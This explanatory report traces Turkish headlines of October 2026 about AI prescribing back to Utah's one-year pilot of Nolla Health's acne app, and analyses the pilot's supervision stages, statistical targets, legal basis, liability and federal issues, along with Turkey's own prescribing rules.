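# AI authority to examine patients and prescribe: the October 2026 Turkish headlines, the Utah pilot they described, and the position in Turkey

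## Is Turkey giving AI the authority to examine patients and prescribe?

No Turkish decision, bill or ministry plan to let artificial intelligence (AI) examine patients or write prescriptions had come to light by 6 December 2026. The Turkish headlines of October 2026 that seemed to announce one were about the US state of Utah. A one-year pilot began there on 5 October, as Samanyolu Haber reported in *ABD'de yapay zekâya reçete yetkisi* (2026). In the pilot, an app from the company Nolla Health assesses adults with mild or moderate acne and picks a skin treatment. At first, doctors check every prescription before it goes out.

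Doctors have used software for years to help read scans and check doses. Utah's pilot goes further because the software itself chooses a drug for a patient with a new complaint. In nearly every country, only licensed people may do that. Most are doctors, though some places also let dentists, nurses or pharmacists prescribe within limits. Each country or state grants these licences for its own territory, so Utah's permission has no effect for patients or doctors in Turkey.

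### The headlines

The earliest Turkish report of the pilot appears to be Euronews' *ABD'de yapay zeka, doktor muayenesi olmadan reçete yazmaya başladı* (2026), published on the evening of 7 October. The headline means "In the US, AI has begun writing prescriptions without a doctor's examination". The Turkish also begins with the country, and the summary names Utah.

A little over three hours later, at 1:24 a.m. on 8 October, the news site Haberler.com published *Tıp dünyasında tarihi adım! Yapay zekaya muayene ve reçete yetkisi geliyor* (2026), or "Historic step in the world of medicine! Authority to examine and prescribe is coming for AI". The headline doesn't mention a country, but the site filed the story under world news, and the summary below it opens with Utah. The summary gives acne as the only condition at the start and mentions a plan to widen the scheme if it succeeds. Son Dakika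 (2026) ran the same headline and summary in its own world section, with a timestamp that matches to the second, so the two pages amount to one report.

The headline is ambiguous because it doesn't say who is granting the authority. Its second half literally reads "to AI, examination and prescription authority is coming", so a reader can't tell which government is acting. Turkish editors also use this formula for domestic health policy. Haberler's *Sağlıkta yeni dönem* (2026), published on the same site in August, reported a real Turkish rule change under a full headline meaning "New era in healthcare: drug authority for family doctors". Cumhuriyet's *Raporlu ilaç kullanan hastalar için yeni düzenleme geliyor* (2026), published on 10 October, used the same verb, *geliyor* ("is coming"), and reported a real Turkish plan. Neither headline names a country, since Turkish readers of domestic news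 don't need one. The AI headline follows the same pattern, so someone who saw only the headline could fairly have taken it for Turkish news. How many people did so is unknown.

Later headlines varied in whether they named the US. On the morning of 8 October, Turktime's *Yapay zekaya reçete yetkisi verildi* ("AI given authority to prescribe") named it in the second half of the headline. The name "Haberler.com" appears out of place mid-sentence in the summary, which suggests that an editor had adapted the earlier story. On 9 October the broadcaster TGRT Haber published *Yapay zeka resmen doktor oluyor* (Makas, 2026), under a headline that means "AI is officially becoming a doctor: it will examine patients and write prescriptions". That headline doesn't name a country either, and TGRT filed the story under technology, which gives less indication than a world section would that the news is foreign.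 The first word of the summary is Utah. A day later, Haber's *Yapay zeka doktor oldu! ABD'de reçete dönemi başladı* (2026) ("AI has become a doctor! The prescription era has begun in the US") again named the US.

The technology site DonanımHaber used two titles for its undated page, *Dünyada ilk*. The page's own title continues with "AI given a doctor's authority in the US". The title shown when someone shares the link is "AI given a doctor's authority will examine patients and prescribe drugs", and the US appears only in the smaller text underneath.

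Naming Utah in the headline was easy. Kalaycı (2026) had done so in July with *Utah'ta Yapay Zekâ Reçete Tartışması Büyüyor* ("Debate over AI prescriptions grows in Utah"), a story on an earlier Utah programme for repeat prescriptions.

### The search for a Turkish plan

Four searches of Turkish news on 6 December 2026 found no official statement or bill that would let AI prescribe. The searches did not cover the Health Ministry's website, the Official Gazette (where the state publishes laws and regulations) or parliament's records of bills, and none specifically targeted draft regulations. They could therefore have missed an obscure draft.

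A decision of this size probably could not have stayed obscure, though, since a much smaller change to prescribing authority made national news in August. That change allowed family doctors to prescribe leflunomide, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bakan Memişoğlu*, a report of 29 August, it came in a published amendment to the rules of the Social Security Institution, the state health insurer, and Health Minister Kemal Memişoğlu announced it on social media.

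Memişoğlu has also spoken about AI since the headlines, and the reports of those speeches contain nothing about prescribing. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bakan Memişoğlu* of 21 October reports that two weeks after the headlines, at a summit in Seoul, the minister said Turkey was spreading the use of AI in health services and that compassion and the human bond must not be lost to the technology. At a health technology event in late November, Memişoğlu spoke about doctors' access to records. Yeni Akit's *Türk sağlık sisteminde yapay zekâ devrimi!* (2026) summarises the speech as saying that digital systems and AI let a physician open a patient's whole medical history with one click, and that the data in e-Nabız, the ministry's national platform for personal health records, help with early and correct diagnosis.

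The closest Turkey has to such a plan does not involve AI. Patients with a chronic illness can get a "drug report", in which a specialist certifies that they need a certain medicine for a set period, such as six months. They must still return to a doctor for each new prescription, every three months according to Cumhuriyet. Memişoğlu wants to end those visits. Sputnik Türkiye's *Raporlu ilaçlarda önemli değişiklik* (2026) explains that a doctor would prescribe the drug once, and the pharmacy would dispense it monthly for as long as the report was valid and the treatment stayed the same. The Labour and Social Security Ministry was still preparing the change on 10 October. The plan would make a doctor's decision last longer, but would not give anyone new decision-making power.

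In the same interview, Memişoğlu spoke of examining elderly patients remotely and prescribing for them under a home-care scheme that was running in two cities. The scheme links home care, palliative care and family doctors through shared records. Memişoğlu did not describe software making any decisions in it, though a hurried reader might connect the scheme with AI too.

If Turkey wanted to take up the question, it could do so in the law on the medical profession that is now in preparation. In July the doctors' union Hekimsen asked for an open drafting process and for attention to its own draft, according to Haberler's *HEKİMSEN’den ’Hekimlik Meslek Yasası’ için ortak akıl ve şeffaflık çağrısı* (2026). A week after the AI headlines, the union's leaders discussed the draft law in parliament. Haberler's *HEKİMSEN TBMM'de hekimlerin haklarını ve Hekimlik Meslek Kanunu'nu görüştü* (2026) also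 lists doctors' housing, malpractice and fire-resistant tree planting among the topics, but not AI. This is weak evidence about what the draft contains, since the article only summarizes one visit.

Parliament also has a research commission on AI. Its chair, Fatih Dönmez, wrote in September that the country has to build the security, legal and governance infrastructure of the AI age (Anadolu Ajansı, *TBMM Yapay Zeka Araştırma Komisyonu Başkanı Dönmez'den "yapay zeka" değerlendirmesi*). His wording suggests that this framework is not yet in place.

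### What an examination and a prescription are

In a medical examination, a clinician gathers evidence to judge what is wrong with a patient and what to do about it. The clinician looks, listens and presses where it hurts, but much of the examination consists of asking about earlier illnesses, allergies, other medicines and the patient's worries. Tests and scans inform the clinician's judgement but do not replace it. Fatih Karaaslan, a surgeon at Memorial Kayseri Hospital, made this point about AI in Haberler's *Prof. Dr. Karaaslan, yapay zekanın hekim değerlendirmesini geçemeyeceğini söyledi* (2026). Karaaslan warned that patients should not treat a chatbot's answer as a firm diagnosis, and that a finding on an MRI scan does not by itself mean the patient needs an operation.

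A prescription is an instruction to give a patient a particular drug, at a particular dose, for a particular length of time. A pharmacist may not supply a prescription-only medicine without one. An initial prescription, the first a patient gets of a drug for a condition, requires an assessment of the patient. A renewal extends a decision that a licensed clinician has already made. Turkey's drug-report plan covers only repeat supplies, while the Utah acne pilot covers initial prescriptions, which are harder to get right because there is no earlier judgement to rely on.

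One common argument for reserving this work for licensed people is that a medicine strong enough to help can also do harm, and whether it does often depends on facts that patients don't know are important. Patients also can't easily judge the advice they get, so the state checks the adviser's training for them. Licensing also makes someone accountable for mistakes, since a doctor who prescribes carelessly can lose the right to practise or end up in court. Regulators can test software much as they test a medical student, perhaps more thoroughly, but they can't punish it. If software makes the decision, a company, a supervising doctor or the state has to answer for the result, and somebody has to decide in advance which one.

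### From advice to autonomous prescribing

How much this matters depends on when the doctor is involved. For example, a hypothetical 26-year-old patient, Elif, fills in a form about her acne, adds photographs, and mentions in a comment box that she hopes to become pregnant soon. Many acne creams contain retinoids, which doctors generally tell women to avoid during pregnancy and while trying to conceive. If the software overlooks her comment, it could choose a retinoid cream.

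With **decision support**, Elif sees a doctor, and the software suggests the cream on the doctor's screen. The doctor talks to her, makes the decision and signs for it. The doctor would probably catch the software's mistake, since a doctor considering retinoids will ask about pregnancy anyway. Turkish specialists describe their own use of AI this way. Özgür Mehtap, president of the Turkish Society of Hematology, says in Haberler's *Hematoloji Derneği Başkanı Mehtap, yapay zekanın hekimin yerini almadığını söyledi* (2026) that AI supports diagnosis, staging, treatment and follow-up in haematology, and that for now it remains an assistant.

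Under **prior review** there is no appointment. The software writes the prescription, and a physician reads Elif's form and approves or rejects the prescription before it takes effect. A careful physician sees her comment and stops the cream. But the physician sees only what the software collected, and would not have known about Elif's plans if she had not mentioned them.

Prior review also puts the physician in an awkward position. Tombak (2026), in *Sağlıkta Yapay Zekâ*, argues that the main risk of medical AI is that doctors will lose the power to decide but still carry the responsibility, rather than that they will disappear. A doctor approving a long queue of software-written prescriptions is close to that situation, since most of the reasoning may come from the software.

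Under **retrospective review**, the physician checks the prescription only after it has gone out. If the checks are weekly, Elif may have used the cream for several days before anyone reads her comment. The doctor can then tell her to stop, and the company can correct the software for the next patient.

**Autonomous prescribing** means that software decides on a prescription and issues it without a clinician approving it first. By that definition, prescribing is already autonomous under retrospective review, where physicians check prescriptions only after they are issued. The protection this gives depends on how many they check. If they check every prescription, they will eventually get to Elif's. If they check only a sample, they may never see hers, and the pharmacist, or Elif reading the package leaflet, would have to spot the problem.

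### What the Turkish reports said about the doctors

Among the October reports, Makas described the pilot correctly in one sentence, saying that doctors examine the first 100 prescriptions in advance and that the next 400 are reviewed afterwards in weekly checks. Samanyolu Haber gave the fullest account. It reported that two doctors licensed in Utah check each prescription in the first stage, that later stages use retrospective checks and then sampling, and that the state must approve each change of stage in writing. It also told readers explicitly that the AI does not start out working without medical supervision.

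A Haber reported that AI could now prescribe without any doctor's approval or control. That is wrong, because in the pilot's opening stage a doctor must still approve prescriptions before they are issued. If the pilot gets far enough, advance approval will no longer be required, but physicians will still check samples. The mistake may come from the announcement A Haber quotes, which hails the first US approval for an AI to prescribe a patient's medicine from start to finish. Software can carry out every step from start to finish and still need a doctor to check the result before the prescription is issued.

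Haberler worded its summary more carefully, writing that the pilot would open the way to prescribing without a doctor's approval. That fairly describes the scheme's aim. Turktime wrote in its summary that prescriptions would be issued without a doctor's involvement, but reported a few paragraphs later that specialists would review the first 100.

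## How does the Utah acne pilot work?

Nolla Health is the trading name of Magic Health, a New York company that sold acne care through an app before the pilot. In that regular service, clinicians oversee the software. The pilot lets the software prescribe by itself, but only after it has spent some weeks under close supervision and met targets.

### A patient's route through the app

Suppose Elif, the 26-year-old with acne from the earlier example, lives in Salt Lake City. She can enrol because the pilot is open to Utah residents aged 18 and over with mild to moderate acne. She downloads Nolla's app, Nolla Derm, and subscribes for $4.99 a month. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes much of Nolla's announcement, she then verifies her identity, gives informed consent, fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles.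 The software analyses the pictures, maps her skin and draws up a treatment plan, which can include a prescription. Nolla says the whole process takes 10 to 15 minutes.

For the first 100 patients, a physician must then approve the prescription. After that, it goes to Elif or a local pharmacy. She checks in through the app every week. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that patients who are doing well continue, and those who aren't getting the results they want are transferred to one of the company's clinicians. Elif can also message a physician at any time at no extra charge.

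The price of $4.99 is far below the $59 a month that Nolla Health advertised for its clinician-overseen acne app in a September 2025 press release. But $4.99 is a discounted rate, and in the opening stage every prescription still takes two physicians' time, so the difference doesn't measure the cost of the doctors. The company may well be losing money on these patients.

The software may prescribe only topical drugs, such as creams and gels applied to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a short list of permitted treatments, but ABC News and KSL don't name the drugs on it. Prescription topical drugs for acne usually contain a retinoid (which helps unblock pores), an antibiotic such as clindamycin, or azelaic acid. If a patient needs anything that isn't topical, Fadul's team takes over.

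That restriction probably does more for safety than any of the reviews. The acne drugs with the worst side effects are mostly taken by mouth. Isotretinoin, a capsule for severe acne, can cause serious birth defects, and antibiotic tablets and hormonal treatments also carry risks. Treatments applied to the skin mostly cause redness, dryness and stinging, so a bad choice among them will usually just irritate the skin or fail to improve the acne.

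Elif hopes to become pregnant, which remains a problem because the list could include a retinoid cream. The questionnaire collects basic health information, including family history, but neither news report gives the questions, so it is unclear whether the app asks about pregnancy and whether a "yes" would send her to a clinician.

### What the company agreed to

The pilot's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a contract that changes how state rules apply to this one product. The contract lasts twelve months from the day Nolla makes the software available and notifies the Office in writing. The Office cannot grant such a contract alone, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the state's Division of Professional Licensing is also a party.

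The contract includes a statement that Utah is not endorsing or approving Nolla's use of AI, and Nolla may not suggest otherwise in its advertising. Zach Boyd, the Office's director, told KSL that the state can let a company run an unusual business model "for a little while" and assess whether it could be beneficial. Utah has therefore authorised the pilot without determining that the software is safe.

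Nolla is mainly responsible if the software harms someone. Its terms of service cannot disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the software's outputs, and it had to submit those terms to the Office before launch. A patient who suffers physical harm can still sue under any law that the agreement leaves in force.

Nolla may not sell, lease or license patients' data. It may share data for a few purposes, such as filling a prescription, running its servers or obeying a court order. It may, however, promote a specific product to patients in the app if it clearly labels the advertisement and discloses any business tie behind it. This is a little uncomfortable in an app that also picks the patient's medicine, although the label would at least let the patient recognize the advertising.

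The rules for how the software works come from Nolla's own proposal and safety protocol, which the contract incorporates as an attachment, Schedule B. Nolla can't use the agreement to offer anything outside that proposal. The parties can amend the proposal during the year if all of them sign the change.

### Three stages of supervision

Supervision loosens in three steps, which ABC News sets out from the company's announcement.

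| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 100 | Two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| Two | Up to the 500th patient, or about 500 more (accounts differ) | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week | Eight weeks |
| Three | All later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect | None reported |

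Nolla has to meet safety targets and get written approval from the state to move up a stage. The targets include 95% agreement between the software and the physicians, and no serious adverse events, such as death, a threat to life, hospital admission or lasting disability.

The accounts conflict on the size of stage two. According to Bruce, it ends at the 500th patient, which fits the Turkish report by Makas of 400 patients after the first 100. Fadul told KSL that it would cover approximately the next 500, for a total of about 600. ABC News wrote "up to 500 patients", which could mean either. None of these accounts quotes Schedule B, the text that binds Nolla, on this point, so the size remains unclear, but it makes little difference to what the pilot can prove.

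The pilot began on 5 October. Given the minimum length of each stage, stage one could not have ended before 2 November, and stage two cannot end before 28 December. On 6 December, the pilot therefore could not yet have reached stage three, in which physicians review only a sample. If Nolla has followed the rules, physicians have so far either approved each prescription in advance or reviewed it within about a week. Stage three can last at most nine months unless the parties extend the agreement, and it will be shorter if patients are slow to sign up.

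### What the targets can show

Suppose the physicians endorse exactly 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the lowest score that meets the target. Those 100 patients are a small sample, and another 100 would probably give a slightly different score. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible long-run agreement rates, using a method that captures the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100. (This 95% is unrelated to the target.) Here the interval runs from about 89% to 98%, so physicians might object to the software's prescriptions for one patient in nine, or for only one in fifty, even though it has just passed.

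This is still a decent filter. Software with a true agreement rate of 90% would score 95 or better on 100 patients only about 6% of the time, while software with a true rate of 97% would pass about 92% of the time. In stage two, the interval would narrow to between 93% and 97% if physicians endorsed 475 of 500 prescriptions.

The same 5% disagreement rate would have different consequences at each stage. In stage one, a physician stops the prescription before the patient gets it. In stage two, with 400 or 500 patients, 20 to 25 people would receive a treatment that the reviewing physician would not have endorsed. In stage three, most such cases would never reach a reviewer. If the software mishandled ten patients in the same way in one month, and none of them reported a side effect, there would be about a 35% chance that a physician reviewed none of the ten, since only one case in ten is sent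 for review.

A target of zero serious adverse events is the weaker of the two, even though it looks as strict as possible. If the software caused such an event in 3% of patients, each patient would have a 97% chance of avoiding one, and the chance that all 100 avoided one would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. Statisticians conventionally treat a result less likely than that as evidence against the assumed rate. A clean record in 100 patients therefore rules out rates above about 3%, but not lower ones. Dividing three by the number of patients gives a quick estimate of this limit. With no events in 500 patients, the true rate could still be about 0.6%, and with none in 600, about 0.5%.

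Those upper limits are very high for an acne cream, since nobody would accept one that put one user in 200 in hospital. If careless prescribing seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would still be about a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients was seriously harmed. The calculation also assumes that Nolla hears of every event. A patient who ends up in an emergency department may stop opening the app, and if Nolla heard of only half the events, the limits would double. Finally, the calculation assumes that the software stays the same, because results from an old version are weaker evidence about an updated one.

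Most of the harms an acne app is likely to cause wouldn't count towards this target, because they aren't serious adverse events. A patient might spend three months on a cream that doesn't suit her, or use an antibiotic gel she didn't need, which encourages resistant bacteria. She might also have rosacea, a different condition that can look like acne and that some acne products irritate. Some of these harms wouldn't be visible in time, because acne creams commonly take six to twelve weeks to work and stage one can finish in four.

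### Why agreement is not the same as being right

Physicians in the pilot review the software's proposals and decide whether to approve them. This is an easier test for the software than having physicians examine the patient, write their own prescription and compare the two. Several creams are often reasonable for mild acne, so a physician can honestly approve the software's choice even if they would have picked a different one. Software that gave nearly everyone the same standard cream might score very well. People also tend to accept a suggestion already in front of them, particularly when they have many cases to review.

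A second reviewer guards against carelessness by the first, but both see only what the app collected. If the app misses Elif's plans, both reviewers will approve the software's decision, and it will be counted as correct.

An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight. Nolla would meet the target with five objections in 100 cases, whether they were minor objections to the strength of a gel or objections to retinoid prescriptions for women trying to conceive. The state officials who must approve the next stage would ideally ask which they were. Dermatologists also differ among themselves, so the software may sometimes be right when a reviewer objects. Each prescription has two reviewers, who may object to different things, and the published description doesn't cover how Nolla scores a split.

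Patients care about whether their skin clears up without the treatment harming them. The best way to find out would be to assign patients at random to the software or a clinician, then have someone who doesn't know which treated them judge their skin after three months. ABC News and KSL describe no such comparison. The agreement does allow some outside scrutiny, since Nolla may share data for "statistical validation" with auditors vetted by the Office if it removes patients' identities first. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) also reports that outside evaluators are part of the state's wider programme.

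### The case for starting with acne

Nolla's announcement describes acne as "well understood, low risk, and backed by decades of clinical evidence", which is broadly true of mild acne. Acne also suits an app because it can mostly be assessed from phone photos. Much of a medical examination involves touching patients and following up on odd answers, which an app does badly or not at all. The main drawback is that a dermatologist in the room may notice things the patient didn't come about, such as a suspicious mole on the neck or signs of a hormonal disorder, while the app has only a form and five pictures of the face.

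More broadly, the company argues that the app improves access to care by sparing patients the wait for a dermatologist and the cost of the visit. Fadul told KSL that dermatologists could then spend less time on basic acne and more on melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Boyd made a similar case for the state, citing a shortage of workers, long waits and high prices. A fair judgment of the app's error rate therefore compares it with what patients would otherwise have done. Someone who would have seen a good dermatologist next week gains little from the app except a lower bill, but someone who would have waited for months or bought whatever a video recommended could gain quite a lot, even if the software is occasionally wrong. A survey of Nolla's patients could show, at little cost, how many belong to each group.

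Fadul also told KSL that the company had tested the software on more than 10,000 cases before the launch, and he described the live pilot as "just a chance to do it live". That many cases could measure an agreement rate to within about half a percentage point, but Fadul gave no score. KSL's article doesn't mention a published study or explain where the cases came from or who judged the answers. Without those details, the number of cases is little evidence of how well the software works. Tests on stored cases also miss some of what goes wrong with real patients, who take blurry photos, skip questions, forget which creams they already use and sometimes react badly to a new prescription.

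### Objections and results so far

Utah announced the acne pilot with several other health projects. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) lists University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health among the organisations that signed contracts to test tools and report back. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) calls the state's programme controversial and notes that three of the new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review.

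Some of that controversy predates Nolla. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern in April about Doctronic, the state's earlier pilot for repeat prescriptions. Boyd told KSL that members of the board helped develop the acne pilot. The state may have wanted to avoid a second letter, and the members' involvement doesn't mean that the board as a whole supports the pilot.

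ABC News and KSL quote only the company and the state, with no independent dermatologist. Such a dermatologist might worry that Nolla has a financial incentive to prescribe. It earns its income from subscriptions, and patients may cancel if the software turns them away or tells them to buy an ordinary face wash. The agreement rate would reveal overprescribing only if reviewers objected to it, and a physician may see little reason to refuse a mild cream to someone who has asked for help. It would be useful to know how often the software decides against a prescription, but the published targets don't include that figure.

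Nolla has to report to the state every month. Boyd said the reports cover information such as the number of patients served and any outcomes observed. Two reports should have been due by early December. KSL doesn't report any plan to publish them, and its article and ABC News' both date from the pilot's first three days, too early for results. The Office would probably help most by releasing the cases in which physicians disagreed with the software, with their reasons. Other regulators would learn more from a few dozen such cases than from the headline percentage.

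Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation setting general rules, which the Office posted on 24 November for the 2027 session. Under the draft, a review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. Nolla's first stage appears to meet that standard, but the second does not, because physicians review the cases weekly, after patients already have their prescriptions.

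Fadul told KSL that he would like to open the service to patients as young as 13 if the data support it, and he sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza. Nolla is also exploring birth control. The present agreement covers none of this, so the company would need a signed amendment or a new contract. Urinary tract infections and influenza would also be a harder test of the software, because a photograph reveals very little about either.

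## How can Utah let software do what only licensed clinicians may do?

The agency that enforces Utah's licensing laws has agreed not to enforce some of them against Nolla, for this use, for twelve months. Utah has not licensed the company's software to practise medicine. The legal basis is the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024), Title 13, Chapter 72 of the state's code, which provides for regulatory mitigation agreements. These let a company use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere" with that use.

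The Act doesn't mention medicine, and companies can ask for relief from almost any state rule. National Law Review's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* (2026) describes earlier agreements covering a mental health app for teenagers and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions.

### What an agreement changes

The part of an agreement that grants the relief can be very short, as in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which covers the state's earlier pilot for repeat prescriptions. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

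Its Schedule A allows Doctronic's software to authorise renewals of Utah residents' existing prescriptions. The state's Division of Professional Licensing also promises that it "will forgo any enforcement action" for unlawful conduct, which includes working in a licensed profession without a licence. The promise covers only the renewals described in the company's proposal, and only while the company keeps to the terms.

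Schedule A also relaxes the rules on remote care. For example, a provider must normally document a patient's history and symptoms, but the software counts as having done so if it follows the steps in Doctronic's proposal. Unlike other remote providers, it doesn't have to keep medical records for patients.

Nolla's agreement also sets out its relief in a Schedule A. The relief probably takes a similar form, but it must cover diagnosis and a first prescription as well.

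The licensing statute stays the same. The Office of AI Policy can't rewrite a rule, since only the Legislature or the responsible agency can do that, according to the office's FAQ. Another company with an identical acne app would still be breaking the law if it prescribed in Utah.

### How a company gets an agreement

Any company that uses AI in Utah, or wants to, may apply. It must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test, that it has a plan to monitor and reduce the risks, and that the test is small enough for those risks. It must also show "potential substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh identified risks". The words "potential" and "may" make this requirement easy to meet. A company doesn't have to prove that its software is as safe as a doctor. That makes sense if the test is meant to find out, but it means patients depend heavily on the safeguards in the agreement.

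The Act requires each agreement to specify those safeguards, the limits on the company's use of the software, the relief it gets, what it must tell consumers, and what it must report so that the Office can audit it. Nolla's permitted drugs include tretinoin, a retinoid, and according to the FAQ, its software must block pregnant or breastfeeding patients or pass them to a clinician. This safeguard might not catch the problem with Elif's prescription, because she is only hoping to become pregnant and the published list doesn't mention patients in her position.

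The Office must also get the consent of the agency that regulates the field. For medicine this is usually the Division of Professional Licensing, and since May 2026 the Act has required the agency's head to join the agreement. The Office doesn't need the consent of the state's Medical Licensing Board. In April the Utah Department of Commerce told the board's members that the board serves "in an advisory capacity". The Office now shows proposals to a working group of the board and to outside clinicians. Companies must revise their plans in response, but the Act doesn't give either group a veto.

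An agreement can initially last up to twelve months. The company may ask for another twelve months if it does so at least 30 days before the agreement ends. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) raised the maximum number of extensions from one to two, so Nolla's pilot could run until October 2029 if the Office approved both.

### How an agreement ends

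Under the Act, the Office may terminate an agreement "at any time and for any reason", and the company has no property right or licence to take part. This makes the company much easier to remove than a doctor, who can normally demand a hearing before losing a licence. If a company breaks the law or the terms of its agreement, the Office can remove it immediately, and the company faces the usual civil and criminal penalties.

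The state also has a milder response. Nolla must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. The software then stops prescribing autonomously, and physicians go back to reviewing every case.

When a pilot ends, "the relief simply stops, and the rule applies as it did before," according to the FAQ. If Nolla's software issued a prescription the next day, the company would again risk enforcement for unlicensed practice. Doctronic's agreement requires a final report within 30 days, covering any harm to users, complaints and lawsuits.

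### Who is the prescriber, and who answers for harm?

Each prescription goes out under the licence and national provider number of a physician, the "medical prescriber of record" in the FAQ's term. Under retrospective review, the patient may get the drug before this physician has seen the prescription. The Office says a physician can approve repeat prescriptions either directly or through a protocol that physicians set for the software.

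The FAQ also says the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with Doctronic's agreement. The standards still exist, but in that agreement the Division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a clinician solely for being the named prescriber, as long as the clinician doesn't deal directly with the patient or another provider. Doctors might refuse the job without that protection, but it also means that a doctor's name on the prescription offers patients less reassurance than it normally would.

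The promise doesn't stop patients from suing. If a cream injured Elif, she could sue Nolla, and perhaps the physician too. She would be unlikely to recover money from Utah, because under the Act the state is not responsible for losses arising from a company's participation. Doctronic has also agreed to cover any claims against the Office or the Division that arise from its pilot.

The two agreements describe patients' rights differently. Doctronic's preserves every legal remedy of anyone its software harms. Nolla's expressly preserves remedies for people who are "physically harmed", and only under laws that the agreement hasn't waived. If a patient argued that practising without a licence was itself evidence of negligence, Nolla could reply that the state had waived that rule. The difference may not matter much, since patients aren't parties to the contract and the FAQ says they keep all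 their malpractice remedies. Still, the Office would do well to use the broader wording in both.

A right to sue is worth little if the company can't pay. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026), an argument for the programme by a technology-policy think tank, notes that Doctronic and similar companies have to buy malpractice cover for the clinical decisions their AI makes. Under the FAQ, companies may insure themselves instead. A large hospital group can do this safely, but a start-up may have nothing left for patients if it fails.

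It is also unclear how a court would judge the software. In an ordinary malpractice case, the court asks whether the doctor was as careful as a competent doctor would have been. A court might hold software to the same standard, treat it as a defective product, or focus on the physician who agreed to the protocol. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, the law firm Sheppard Mullin's analysis of the Doctronic pilot, concludes that the liability rules are not fully settled and advises clinicians to check their own exposure.

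### What federal law adds

Utah can waive only its own rules. Federal law lets pharmacists dispense certain drugs only on a prescription from "a practitioner licensed by law to administer the drug", according to *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, OurCongress' summary of a bill that would change this. States decide whom to license, and Utah hasn't licensed Nolla's software, so the software probably doesn't count as a practitioner. The pilot therefore relies on the physician's name on the prescription to meet the federal requirement.

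This works well in the pilot's first stage, when physicians approve each prescription. It is less certain to work later, when a physician may have approved only the protocol. American doctors similarly sign standing orders that let pharmacists vaccinate people the doctor never meets. But these orders leave the pharmacist little to decide, whereas Nolla's software diagnoses the patient and picks a drug. Sheppard Mullin's analysis cites no court decision on whether a protocol is enough.

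The second federal issue is whether the software is a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products marketed for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, which can include software. Since 2016 federal law has exempted some decision-support software, which must not analyse medical images and must advise a health professional who can check the reasons for the advice. Nolla's app analyses photographs of patients' skin and, after the first stage, can act before a professional has seen the case, so it seems to fall outside the exemption. However, the FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules against some low-risk software.

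The FDA has been reluctant to get involved so far. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, another law firm's analysis, the agency declined in early 2026 to comment on the Doctronic pilot and called the matter outside its purview. Doctronic's software renews prescriptions after asking the patient questions. Software that diagnoses a skin condition from photographs looks much more like the devices the FDA already regulates, so the agency could easily take a different view of Nolla. The agreement makes Nolla responsible for getting any federal permits it needs and showing them to the Office on request. The FAQ doesn't mention whether Nolla has any.

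A presidential order of December 2025 added some uncertainty by directing federal agencies to identify state AI laws that hinder a national policy of light regulation. States with such laws could face lawsuits or lose funding. Sheppard Mullin notes that the order leaves states' authority over prescribing in place. Utah also seems an unlikely target, since its agreements loosen rules for AI companies.

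The U.S. Congress could settle who counts as a prescriber. A bill, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), would let AI qualify as a "practitioner licensed by law" if the FDA approved, cleared or authorised the technology and a state authorised it to prescribe the drug "pursuant to a statute".

Even if the bill passed, Nolla might not qualify. It would need the FDA's permission, and a court would have to decide whether an agreement under Utah's Act meets the second condition. The Office made the agreement under a statute, but that statute never mentions prescribing.

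Rep. David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill on 7 January 2025, and the House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. In August 2026 the tracking site Modern Action still listed that referral as the latest action. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, which is very unlikely after almost two years in committee.

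### Evidence first, or a vote first?

Zach Boyd, the Office's director, defends temporary exemptions as a way to write better rules. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Utah works to keep AI from getting 'stuck' in regulation* (2026), Boyd warns that regulators could get stuck, and the article explains that pilots must report data the state can use in future regulation. Boyd hopes to learn, among other things, how to keep a human involved. The Center for Data Innovation adds that a pilot tests the old rules as well as the software, because it can show which steps protect patients and which only cause delay.

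This argument is good because lawmakers writing a permanent rule on AI prescribing today would mostly be guessing, and a flawed statute is harder to undo than a contract the Office can cancel quickly. But the argument depends on the pilots producing useful evidence, and a year of agreement rates alone might not be enough for the state to decide whether to change the law.

The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organisation, opposes letting software make these decisions alone. Dinsmore reports that the association is concerned that the Doctronic system lacks full clinical context and accountability, and believes AI should support physicians. Most members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot because they had similar concerns about oversight.

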